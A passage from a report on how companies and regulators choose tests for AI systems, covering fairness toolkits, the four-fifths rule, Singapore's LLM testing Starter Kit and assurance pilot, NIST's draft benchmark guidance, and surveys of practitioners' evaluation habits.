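The setting limits how far these results apply to companies. The participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels, who worked without colleagues, customers or managers. A stronger trial would randomly assign people to a toolkit tutorial, an equally long discussion of fairness without software, or neither. Raters who didn't know the assignments would then judge the participants' work.

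### Changing the problem to fit the toolkit

Deng and colleagues found clearer evidence of narrowing. They studied 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Before the interview, each participant built a model to help Portuguese secondary schools decide which students needed extra tutoring. The participants then explored both toolkits for about half an hour, chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

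Seven participants had set the task up as *regression*, predicting a number such as a grade. Five of them decided to switch to *classification*, which sorts people into categories, after finding that both toolkits supported it better. This could make the model less useful to the school. If the categories are "pass" and "fail", a student likely to miss the pass mark by one point gets the same label as one who is far behind.

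In this experiment, the researchers knew what participants had planned to do before they saw the menu, and heard why they changed their plans. One participant would have chosen classification from the start if they had known which type of problem the toolkits supported. Only two of the 11 raised concerns about changing the problem to suit the software. In a real job, people might be less willing to rebuild a model to suit a toolkit than they were in a short exercise. Fairlearn's function for the demographic parity difference still works only for classification.

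Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute implied. The interview's time limit may have encouraged this, but 14 of 24 practitioners who answered a related survey question said they would look for the fastest solution at work too.

The participants' own methods were not always better. Seven of the nine who identified sex as a sensitive attribute tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex. This often fails because other information can indirectly reveal a person's sex. A packaged parity metric could have shown them that a gap remained.

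Convenience may matter less in the decision to use a toolkit at all. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners. The belief that toolkits would help them in their work best predicted whether they intended to use one, and habit best predicted whether they did. Perceived ease of use did not significantly predict intention. These are correlations, and saying that you use a tool out of habit is close to saying that you use it often. The survey also didn't cover how people choose among a toolkit's metrics, where an easy option might have more effect.

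### The four-fifths rule as a pass mark

Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Many toolkits set the limit with the *four-fifths rule*, which flags a group if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate among the groups.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to hiring guidance that California issued in 1972. By one account, the 80% threshold was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. US federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, when they had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious cases. They described it as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition.

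The legal test has more steps, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The person suing must first show that a hiring practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs. A ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find illegal discrimination.

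Some vendors have turned the rule into a different threshold. Openlayer, which sells AI evaluation software, describes the rule as a legal standard and says that for most companies' models it amounts to a gap of 5 percentage points. By default, its software blocks the deployment of models with a larger gap. The table compares the two thresholds using four examples from Raghavan and Kim and the two versions of the interview model above.

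| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 men, 20 of 100 women | 0.67 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 3 of 10 men, 2 of 10 women | 0.67 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2% of white applicants, 1.5% of Black applicants | 0.75 | Flagged | Passes |
| 90% of white applicants, 73% of Black applicants | 0.81 | Passes | Flagged |
| Interview model with equal selection rates | 1.00 | Passes | Passes |
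| Interview model that selects exactly the qualified | 0.60 | Flagged | Flagged |

The two thresholds coincide only when the higher selection rate is 25%. They give opposite results in the third and fourth rows, and neither adjusts for sample size. If the firm with 20 applicants had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men. Even at the firm with 200 applicants, the gap isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the last two rows, both thresholds pass the interview model that makes 20 mistakes and flag the one that makes none.

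Flagging the more accurate model is reasonable if the flag only prompts someone to check whether the "qualified" labels are fair. Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates can help diagnose discrimination after the fact, but they worry more about developers who use the threshold as a target. Developers often remove the data that contributes to a gap and rebuild the model until it meets the threshold. They could also choose a cut-off score at which two groups pass at similar rates, even though the model ranks one group lower overall. If the employer then interviewed people in order of rank, the lower-ranked group would still be at a disadvantage.

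Watkins and Chen checked seven fairness products in February 2022 and found that six, including AIF360, suggested an 80% threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to other metrics, such as false-positive rates. Fairlearn was the only one that didn't suggest a threshold, but Watkins and Chen mention a data scientist who found none there, looked in AIF360 and used its 80%. Fairlearn's guide now has a section on misuse of the 80% rule, which warns that it can give "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability".

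The guidelines behind the threshold may soon be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the 1978 ones. The Civil Rights Act would still prohibit hiring practices that screen out protected groups without justification. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues that the legal test for any screening tool is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That is a question of validity, which a ratio of selection rates cannot measure.

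### Why practitioners reject published bias tests

Selection rates are of little use for evaluating a chatbot that describes one religion more harshly than another. Such descriptions are a *representational harm*, which occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favorably than others or fails to recognize that it exists. Researchers have published many tests for these harms in language models, including BOLD, one of the datasets on Bedrock's menu.

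*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people whose jobs included measuring representational harms. No more than two of them used any one published test. All 12 had rejected at least one test, and several said they couldn't use any.

Doubts about validity were a major reason. One participant examined a dataset from Jigsaw that was meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors, and found that many examples merely contained words related to gender. Others found mislabeled examples, or tests that came with no definition of the harm they were supposed to measure. Half of the participants were uncomfortable with public datasets under any circumstances because of the risk of contamination.

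Every participant had also rejected tests that didn't fit their product. A team building a workplace assistant, for instance, needed tests based on situations that arise at work rather than in casual conversation. Many participants therefore wrote their own tests from company data. Scores were also hard to interpret. One participant described getting a number and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" The same need for a pass mark leads users of fairness toolkits to the four-fifths rule.

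Some obstacles were unrelated to a test's quality. Agreements with customers prevented one participant from sending data to outside tools, and licensing terms led another to create a new version of a dataset. Others built their own tests because they had no time to search for existing ones. One company wanted a short list of cases that every new version must pass, but its staff didn't know how to reduce a large benchmark to "the 30 cases that should not fail".

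These practitioners were much more selective than the newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because measuring harm was their job. The sample also likely overrepresents people who had trouble with published tests. The researchers emailed 73 strangers, interviewed one of them, and found the other participants through contacts, social media and referrals. The interviews show why some specialists reject packaged tests, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

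Adapting a general resource also takes work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) studied 13 practitioners at seven organizations who tailored a fairness checklist to their products. Tailoring it created new tasks and disagreements about values, but may have helped colleagues develop a shared vocabulary.

Writing a test in-house doesn't guarantee a good one. Earlier research had documented published tests giving inconsistent results, but none of Harvey and colleagues' participants reported rejecting a test for that reason. They may overlook the same problem in their own tests. Several also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. An organization that does this may never learn how common those harms are, even if it doesn't use a vendor's menu.

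## Singapore: a test menu written by a government

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has written an evaluation menu for anybody who builds on language models, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google write menus for their own platforms. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, offer a free toolkit called Project Moonshot and voluntary guidelines called the Starter Kit.

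### From market norms to five risks

Moonshot came first, in 2024. The AI Verify Foundation describes it as an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with *red teaming*, deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system misbehave. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reports that organizations only had to connect their application and choose from pre-established criteria. In a primer, the AI Verify Foundation (2024) explains that Moonshot includes benchmarks from HELM and Google's BIG-bench collection for "compatibility with market norms". Comparability therefore shaped this menu too, although users could add their own datasets.

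The guidelines in version 1.0 of IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) start from risks instead. A team first decides which of five risks matter for its application and sets a pass mark for each, then runs the tests and compares the results with those marks. IMDA also lists "core benchmarks" that a team can use if they fit its situation.

| Risk | What to test in the application's replies | Core benchmarks in January 2026 |
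|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Correct answers within its subject, and suitable responses to questions outside it | Three, on facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia and on Singapore's law, all in development |
| Bias in decision making | Differences between groups, and whether changing one personal attribute changes the decision | None |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | One available in Moonshot, two in development |
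| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | None |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks in the user's message or hidden in other material | One in Moonshot, one on GitHub, one on request, one in development |

The kit also covers tests of an application's parts, such as its search step, because an application can retrieve the wrong document and still answer correctly.

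IMDA describes the five as the most common risks that enterprises face with these applications. It drew on a pilot with more than 30 companies, a public consultation with feedback from over 60, industry workshops, two government technology agencies and recent research. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* page has an earlier list of four risks that does not include bias.

IMDA lists no core benchmark for bias because each use has its own definition of fairness. The online retailer with the returns chatbot could send the same refund request under different customers' names and compare the decisions. This would catch the unequal treatment that Foundry's Hate and Unfairness evaluator could miss, but the retailer would have to write the test itself.

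For custom tests, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a wider one.

### Pass marks before results

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark and tells organizations to set their own before testing, so that they don't change it to suit the scores. Where no absolute standard exists, a team can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version of the application. The team may adjust the mark afterwards if it can justify the change.

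One of IMDA's examples is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, so an agency that ran the full set could pass with 80 unsafe replies. The reasoning is that most users are benign and no application can resist every attack. But for the most serious failures, such as harmful specialist advice, one unsafe reply requires an investigation whatever the overall score.

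Zero failures can still be weak evidence. If a share p of replies to some type of prompt is unsafe, the chance that n independent prompts reveal at least one unsafe reply is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails on 1% of prompts, a 200-prompt test has an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure, so about one test in eight would miss the problem. IMDA repeats a claim by one of the pilot's testers that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The claim is wrong. By the same calculation, 10,000 prompts would reveal a failure only 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

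### Seventeen applications and their testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organizations that were deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). About half of the 33 organizations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport and software companies. Twelve applications served staff and five served outside users. Outside testers had to test each application as a whole, so this was product-level evaluation.

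Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy was the most common choice, in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were chosen in nine cases each, and unfair bias and damage to reputation in five each. The testers used four sources of test cases, often more than one at a time.

| Source of test cases | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users and unusual situations | 10 | Adding missing values and numerical errors to 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
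| Data specific to the application | 9 | Having a model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Red teaming | 7 | Trying to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential information |
| Ready-made benchmarks | 5 | Checking a health chatbot for generally unsafe content |

The Foundation's summary ranks application-specific data first, ahead of simulation, and describes ready-made benchmarks as rarely used. These benchmarks helped with general risks such as toxic content, but testers didn't use them to check whether answers matched a deployer's internal documents. Testers therefore relied largely on custom tests to check for inaccuracy, the most common concern.

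In 13 of the 17 cases, the pairs had major difficulty finding or generating suitable test data. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, usually to run only a few hundred test cases. For scoring, 13 or 14 of the cases used judge models and 13 or 14 used human reviewers (the report's text and table swap the two figures), and the reviewers often checked the judge models' work.

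Custom metrics didn't make labels more consistent. Standard Chartered's test of an email-writing tool measured "robustness" by how similar the drafts were when the input stayed the same, while Bedrock uses the term for how much replies change after a typo in the input.

The pilot is good evidence that these organizations needed tests no menu supplied. But it may overstate how much other organizations need such tests, because the testers sell specialist testing and most of them used their own commercial platforms. IMDA and the Foundation also didn't ask for the test results, so their report can't show whether the custom tests found more faults than ready-made ones would have.

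### A hospital's summaries and an airport's chatbot

Changi General Hospital's application summarizes medical reports and uses clinical guidelines to recommend follow-up checks for each patient. The obvious test was to have a judge model score the summary by comparing the application's final output with a medical expert's version. The Foundation warns that such a score, like Google's pass rate, may weight everything equally, even though a single fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can be decisive.

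The testing firm SoftServe added two checks. One compared the facts the application extracted with an expert-verified list. The other used the decision tree in the guidelines, a fixed series of if-then rules, to work out which recommendation followed from those facts. Together, they can show where an error began.

| Are the extracted facts correct? | Does the recommendation follow from them? | Where to look for the fault |
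|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No fault found |
| Yes | No | The step that applies the guidelines |
| No | Yes | The step that reads the reports |
| No | No | Both steps |

Both checks ran as ordinary code, without a judge model. The hospital had historical patient records, but people had to annotate them before SoftServe could use them for automatic tests. A general menu couldn't have included these checks, because they depend on one set of guidelines and on access to the application's intermediate results.

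Changi Airport's AskMax, which answers travelers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport, is closer to the retailer's chatbot. The airport and the testing firm PRISM Eval turned concerns about safety, public trust and reputation into six categories of unwanted behavior, including misinformation and hate. PRISM Eval's software then sent AskMax thousands of hostile prompts, scored the replies with a judge model and refined the prompts to make them more effective.

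On that test alone, a chatbot that refused every request would look excellent. A second firm, Guardrails AI, therefore simulated a wide range of users, based on profiles it had developed with the airport's staff. It looked for invented answers and unnecessary refusals as well as toxic content. The metric for unnecessary refusals was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

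Suppose the chatbot refuses 50 of 1,000 questions and should have answered 20 of those 50. Its false-refusal rate is 40%, although it wrongly refused only 2% of all the questions. A chatbot that wrongly refused one question and answered the rest would score 100%. A team that uses this metric should therefore also report the number of refusals.

### Who chooses the tests and who benefits

IMDA doesn't sell language models, so it has less reason than Amazon or Microsoft to favor tests that make a particular model look good. It also develops tests that a global vendor may have little reason to build, such as one on Singapore's law. But IMDA has its own interest in getting companies to adopt AI and in seeing a market for testing firms grow, and the AI Verify Foundation's members include technology companies such as IBM and Google. Guidance that recommends custom tests also creates work for the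 firms that helped to shape it.

The Starter Kit differs most clearly from Bedrock and Foundry in what users must decide first. Users can pick a task type on Bedrock, or accept Foundry's preselected evaluators, without naming anything that could go wrong. Teams following the Starter Kit consider how people will use the application, which failures could result and how much harm those failures would do before they choose any tests.

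Moonshot's software makes that thinking easier to skip, because the user can pick a risk to test with one click and without giving a reason. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a "cookbook", a ready-made set of tests labeled with a risk, which is Data Disclosure in the example. The user then connects GPT-4o as the judge, chooses the number of prompts and receives a grade from A to E.

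The Data Disclosure cookbook also fits badly with the current guidelines, in which IMDA warns that generic public benchmarks won't cover the sensitive data a specific application can access. The retailer could get an A without testing whether its chatbot reveals one customer's address to another. The walk-through uses the risk's older name, so it may predate version 1.0. Even so, a team that started with the software instead of the guidelines would have much the same experience as with a commercial menu.

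### NIST's rule: state the purpose first

The US standards institute NIST has drafted more general guidance, called AI 800-2. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It doesn't appear to have published a final version. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers how to choose, run and report benchmarks but doesn't provide a menu of them.

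The draft's first practice is to define the objective of an evaluation, and the second is to select benchmarks that meet it. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that evaluators should state how they will use the result and which construct they want to measure. They should then document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the construct directly or by proxy.

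The retailer might write that it will use the result to decide whether the chatbot can answer customers unsupervised, and that the construct is correct application of the returns policy. To use TruthfulQA, it would then have to explain in writing why the score should predict whether the chatbot applies the policy correctly. A team that picked the benchmark from a list would never have to do this. A team could still choose the benchmark first and invent a purpose afterwards, but colleagues can at least challenge a purpose that is written down.

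A stated purpose can still be too narrow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on capability and should treat reliability as a separate objective. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

Suppose the retailer's team tests two chatbots on 100 tasks, and each completes 70%. One always succeeds on the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If the team runs each task five times, the first chatbot will complete 70 tasks in all five runs, but the second will probably complete only about 17 that consistently, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. The team could send the first chatbot's 30 problem tasks to staff, but it couldn't predict which of the second chatbot's answers would fail.

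NIST has since gone further toward custom tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organization's own objectives. NIST accepted comments on it until 6 October 2026.

### Influence on guidance and on practice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Singapore and the United States, published *Best Practice* in 2026. The document builds on the US government's AI 800-2 and refers readers to Singapore's Starter Kit. It warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". To counter this, it recommends making the decision to automate scoring a separate step and checking automatic scores against human judgments.

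No good evidence yet shows that the Starter Kit or AI 800-2 has changed what organizations in general measure. No study appears to have compared organizations' tests before and after they adopted either one. In February 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 308 stars (bookmarks) and 59 forks (copies) for Moonshot on GitHub, but these figures don't show how many organizations ran a test or changed which tests they ran. The pilot has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD dates to July 2025, but participation doesn't show what the same organizations would have tested on their own.

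The closest thing to a before-and-after account is IMDA's description of CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from documents such as invoices and electricity bills. IMDA reports that CREX didn't know where to begin with AI risks. With guidance from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte, CREX listed common uses of its software and identified three risks: wrong emissions figures, attempts to manipulate the results and leaks of customers' data. According to IMDA, CREX now includes risk assessment and testing in each development cycle. If so, the guidance added measurement at a company that had no systematic plan for it, but CREX had personal help that a company downloading the Starter Kit wouldn't get.

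## What product teams say they measure

Few product teams have a specialist tester or a government adviser to help them decide what to measure. Researchers have studied what teams do on their own mostly by asking them. These studies are small or rely on volunteers, and the researchers asked more about broad methods, such as human review, than about where a metric came from, but the answers do show how teams choose. One participant described how people picked a metric in a meeting and then nobody knew how to use the scores.

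### From every available metric to custom ones

Just before products built on language models became common, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 practitioners who evaluated text-generating software and surveyed 61. Van der Maden and colleagues, who summarize the study, report that 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible despite knowing the metrics' limitations. Zhou and colleagues called this the "kitchen sink" approach. Their sample was mainly academic, and 77% evaluated systems primarily to report results in papers. The researchers thought this pushed people toward familiar metrics.

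Even people who run every available metric are limited to the metrics they can find. Many participants in the fairness-toolkit experiment also tended to run everything on offer.

In September 2023, the MLOps Community, a network for people who run machine-learning systems, surveyed 118 people about evaluation. *Evaluation Survey Insights* (Brinkmann, 2024) reports that about a third used a model to grade outputs, and about a third wrote their own questions and read the answers themselves. Accuracy was important to 89%, but 35% had no correct answers to compare outputs with. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% were in both groups.

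Amazon launched Bedrock's evaluation menu two months after this survey and added judge models to it only in December 2024. A third of the respondents were therefore grading with models well before Bedrock included that option, which suggests that Amazon was following demand. The evidence is limited, because some respondents may have copied ready-made judge prompts from open-source packages, and nobody tracked whether they later used Bedrock.

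In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) examined how Microsoft's product teams evaluated features built on language models. They interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Of the 332 who responded, 182 went on to the questions about language models.

| Statement or practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Testing takes a lot of manual work | 76.6% |
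| Had tried defining custom metrics with experts | 57% |
| Had tried using judge models | 50.6% |
| The choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Teams depend too much on inflexible evaluation infrastructure | 43.1% |
| Teams use common metrics without considering whether they fit | 31.2% |
| Had used Microsoft's in-house frameworks for judge models | 15.4% |

Of the findings in these surveys, the complaint about infrastructure comes closest to evidence that a menu limits its users. One engineer relied on another team's dashboard and sometimes found that it had no data for the past two weeks. Respondents agreed that the shared tools didn't suit every use, but this doesn't show that they gave up measuring anything as a result. More than half had tried writing their own metrics.

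Even inside Microsoft, about 70% of the people who had tried judge models had done so without the ready-made in-house frameworks, assuming that everyone who had used the frameworks had also tried judges. Nahar and colleagues don't say that these frameworks are the evaluators Microsoft sells through Foundry, so the figure is weak evidence about Foundry's customers.

Some of the teams interviewed used judge models even to check whether generated code had valid syntax, which ordinary software can determine exactly. They used an easy, flexible method in place of a better one, although their reasons may have had nothing to do with a vendor's default.

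The response rate was below 3%, and people with strong opinions about evaluation may have been more likely to reply. The figures for practices also include anyone who had tried them even once. Other researchers have since misreported some of the numbers. Van der Maden and colleagues write that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but that figure is a share of respondents. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, whereas Nahar and colleagues report that figure for the complaint that teams lack them.

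### Informal checks and fewer metrics

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at organizations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most built products on models they accessed through another company's service.

| What participants described | Participants out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the product's field | 15 |
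| Trying automated tests | 13 |
| Beginning with informal checks | 12 |
| Struggling to turn results into improvements | 17 |

Participants called the informal checks "vibe checks". They tried the product, often without a plan, and judged whether its replies felt right. Some were more methodical. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud to hear whether they sounded like real people, and recorded a score out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

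The 13 who tried automated tests used very different methods. At least six consulted public benchmarks or rankings to choose a model. Others calculated F1 or BLEU scores, and three used judge models. Nobody reported running a full benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate a finished product. One participant rejected judge models because their verdicts were impossible to trace.

Unlike the researchers in the 2022 study, these practitioners responded to doubts about metrics by using fewer of them. One picked only measures they could act on. Another chose F1 because it gave colleagues a single number, even colleagues who didn't know what F1 was. Precision and recall would have shown whether the system was flagging too much or too little, but the team gave up that detail to make the result easier to present.

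Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, because people can disagree about what a good reply is and standard metrics miss much of what matters. Their interviews also show that these checks can miss problems. One team thought its training chatbot was fine until a younger Black woman tried it and found it patronizing. Recording the developers' own impressions more carefully in a spreadsheet would probably not have revealed the problem.

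Her comment was valid, but the team couldn't tell from it what to change. The fault could have been in the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Another participant had the same difficulty with numbers, saying that a score of 4.6 out of ten was hard to improve without knowing what had caused it. In a system that searches documents before answering, the cause might be the search, the prompt, the model or a combination of them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this problem the *results-actionability gap*.

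One data scientist avoided the gap by working backward from failure. Their team listed outcomes it didn't want, identified the hazards that could lead to them, and turned those hazards into requirements, each with its own test. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken. For the online retailer with the returns chatbot, an unwanted outcome would be a false refund confirmation.

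The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favored people who were already interested in evaluation. They also relied on participants' descriptions of their work and didn't observe it directly. The counts show that these practices exist in varied organizations, but 12 of 19 isn't an estimate of the share of all teams that start with informal checks.

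### How one team settled on groundedness

One of the 19 participants worked on governance for case-management software at a company with more than 500 employees. The software included a chatbot that used customers' documents to answer questions. When colleagues discussed how to evaluate it, the participant noticed that they were "talking about completely different things" and called a meeting to sort out what they meant.

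The designers, product managers and technical staff were thinking about the experience of using the product, while the AI engineers and the participant had something very different in mind. Relevance was another option, but it drew the objection that it was too hard to measure. The group eventually chose groundedness because people rejected it least and product managers understood it best. They could explain it simply as whether an answer came from the customer's documents.

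This was a sensible compromise in some ways. A chatbot that invents facts about a customer's cases could do serious harm, and the team now had a shared definition of one quality. The company, which was more organized than most in the study, had also written cards that standardized its metric definitions across products so that later teams wouldn't have to start again. But groundedness covered little of what the designers and product managers had wanted to know. An answer can come straight from the documents and still be confusing, incomplete or useless to the person who asked.

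The team then used a language model to score groundedness, meaning whether answers matched the retrieved information. The participant asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer. An AI engineer kept pressing for a plan, but the most anyone offered was to "monitor for trends". When the participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. The participant concluded that the team was collecting data without a plan and might ignore results it didn't like.

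A score of 0.5 is hard to act on partly because different faults can produce it. Suppose the score is the share of statements in each answer that are supported, averaged across all answers. One chatbot might give fully supported answers to half the questions and invent everything in the other half, perhaps because its search fails on certain topics. Another might add one invented statement to one supported statement in every answer, perhaps because its instructions encourage it to elaborate. Both would score 0.5. The first team should look at the search and the second at the instructions, but neither could tell that from the average.

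Reading 20 of the lowest-scoring answers would probably distinguish these two cases. The harder problem was that nobody had decided in advance what score was acceptable, who would investigate a lower one, or who had the authority to stop a release. For a similar reason, Singapore's guidelines tell teams to set a pass mark before testing. A vendor's preset pass mark would have given this team a threshold, but it wouldn't have settled whether anyone would act on a score below it.

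Several platforms offer a groundedness metric, but this story doesn't prove that menus shape practice. The participant described disagreement among colleagues and didn't attribute the choice to any platform. The score doesn't identify a tool either. Foundry's groundedness scale runs from 1 to 5, so 0.5 could be a pass rate but not an ordinary score. The team may still have known the term from a vendor's documentation. A ready-made name and definition could make a metric easier to agree on in a meeting, even if the team never uses the platform's menu.

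### Deployed agents and a misplaced 75%

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a later and more technical group in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents already served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Their online survey of people who build agents received 306 valid responses, 86 of which described agents in production or pilots. Because every question was optional, only 31 of those 86 answered the one about evaluation methods.

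Respondents could select several methods. Human review was the most common, at 74% (about 23 of 31 people), followed by judge models at 52% (about 16) and rule-based checks at 42% (about 13). About 12 of the 16 who used judge models also had people check the outputs. The respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error with only 31 answers would be around 15 points for human review and 18 for judge models.

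Some of the interviewed teams combined the two methods. The judge gave each reply a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring replies and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gave them a chance to notice when the judge was wrong despite a high confidence score.

In the study's interviews, 15 of 20 teams (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Of the other five, one had built a benchmark from scratch with answers from experts, and four had assembled theirs from existing material such as support tickets and logs. People often mistakenly attribute the 75% figure to all 306 survey respondents, perhaps because the paper's introduction puts it next to a survey percentage.

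The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring and *A/B tests*, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. These teams may not have rejected packaged metrics, because some built-in evaluators, such as Foundry's Groundedness, work without a set of correct answers.

Teams gave practical reasons for not having benchmarks. In regulated industries, public data was scarce, and two teams had spent months collecting and labeling their own. One company customized its voice agents so heavily for each client that a standard test made no sense. Others had to wait for the real outcome. A team that automated insurance approvals learned about some errors only when they led to financial losses or delays for patients. Coding agents were an exception, because developers could run and test the code immediately.

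The interviews may overstate how often teams do without packaged tools. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own software to run their agents, while 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents, who may be more typical, used a ready-made framework. The interviewed teams' reasons included flexibility and company rules against certain outside libraries, and both could also lead a team to avoid a vendor's evaluators. Most of these teams were in the Americas, and Pan and colleagues present the study as a record of leading practice rather than of all agent development.

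### How common judge models are

The four studies with figures for judge models give very different answers.

| Study | Collected or published | People in the sample | Judge models | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann | Collected September 2023 | 118 in the MLOps Community | About a third | About a third read answers to their own questions |
| Nahar and colleagues | Published 2024 | Up to 182 at Microsoft | 50.6% had tried them | 76.6% reported a lot of manual work |
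| Van der Maden and colleagues | Collected February–May 2025 | 19 interviewed | 3 used them | 12 began with informal checks |
| Pan and colleagues | Collected July–October 2025 | 31 with deployed agents | 52% | 74% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers asked different people different questions. Microsoft's employees had in-house frameworks and data scientists that a five-person startup wouldn't have. Pan and colleagues recruited partly at events about AI agents, where attendees may be quicker to adopt new methods. It seems clear that many teams that used automated scores still had people check outputs.

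Galileo, which sells evaluation software, ran a newer and much larger survey. Its *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026) draws on more than 500 people who work on AI at large companies. The report's main message is that the best teams measure more thoroughly and report more incidents, yet have more reliable AI. This is plausible, since teams that look harder for faults should find more of them. But the message also helps sell evaluation software, and it depends on how Galileo decided which teams were the best. If thorough measurement counted toward that label, the result would be partly circular. Reliable teams may also have larger budgets, which would pay for both more measurement and better engineering.

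### Convenience without a menu

Taken at face value, the interviews suggest that menus don't dictate what organizations measure. Practitioners described using spreadsheets, experts, users' complaints and tests built from their own support tickets. One told van der Maden and colleagues that learning a new evaluation platform often took more effort than it was worth.

The samples probably exaggerate this independence. Someone who volunteers to spend an hour discussing evaluation is more likely than most to have thought about it. A developer who accepted four preselected evaluators and moved on would have little to say, and might not consider accepting them a choice. The studies are therefore most likely to miss the people whom defaults affect most.

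Several teams nevertheless chose easy metrics for internal reasons. They chose groundedness because it was easy to explain to product managers, and F1 because it fitted on a slide. Ease of measurement may even influence which products companies build. Among 66 respondents with deployed agents, 80% cited higher productivity as a reason for using them, while only 12% cited reducing risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because an agent's work is hard to check, since timing a task is much easier than counting the mistakes an agent prevented.

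A default menu could strengthen managers' tendency to ask for a single number, because it makes a metric easy to run as well as easy to explain. The interviews can't show how much difference this makes, since the managers might have asked for a single number even if no evaluation platform had offered default metrics.

### What public code shows

Code is better evidence than developers' memory because it records which tests they wrote. A test function is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 110,891 from 439 applications built with them. They then classified samples of 377 and 382 functions, respectively, by hand.

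One of the study's ten categories was DeepEval, an open-source package of ready-made evaluators, many of which use judge models. It is the closest thing in the study to a vendor's evaluation menu.

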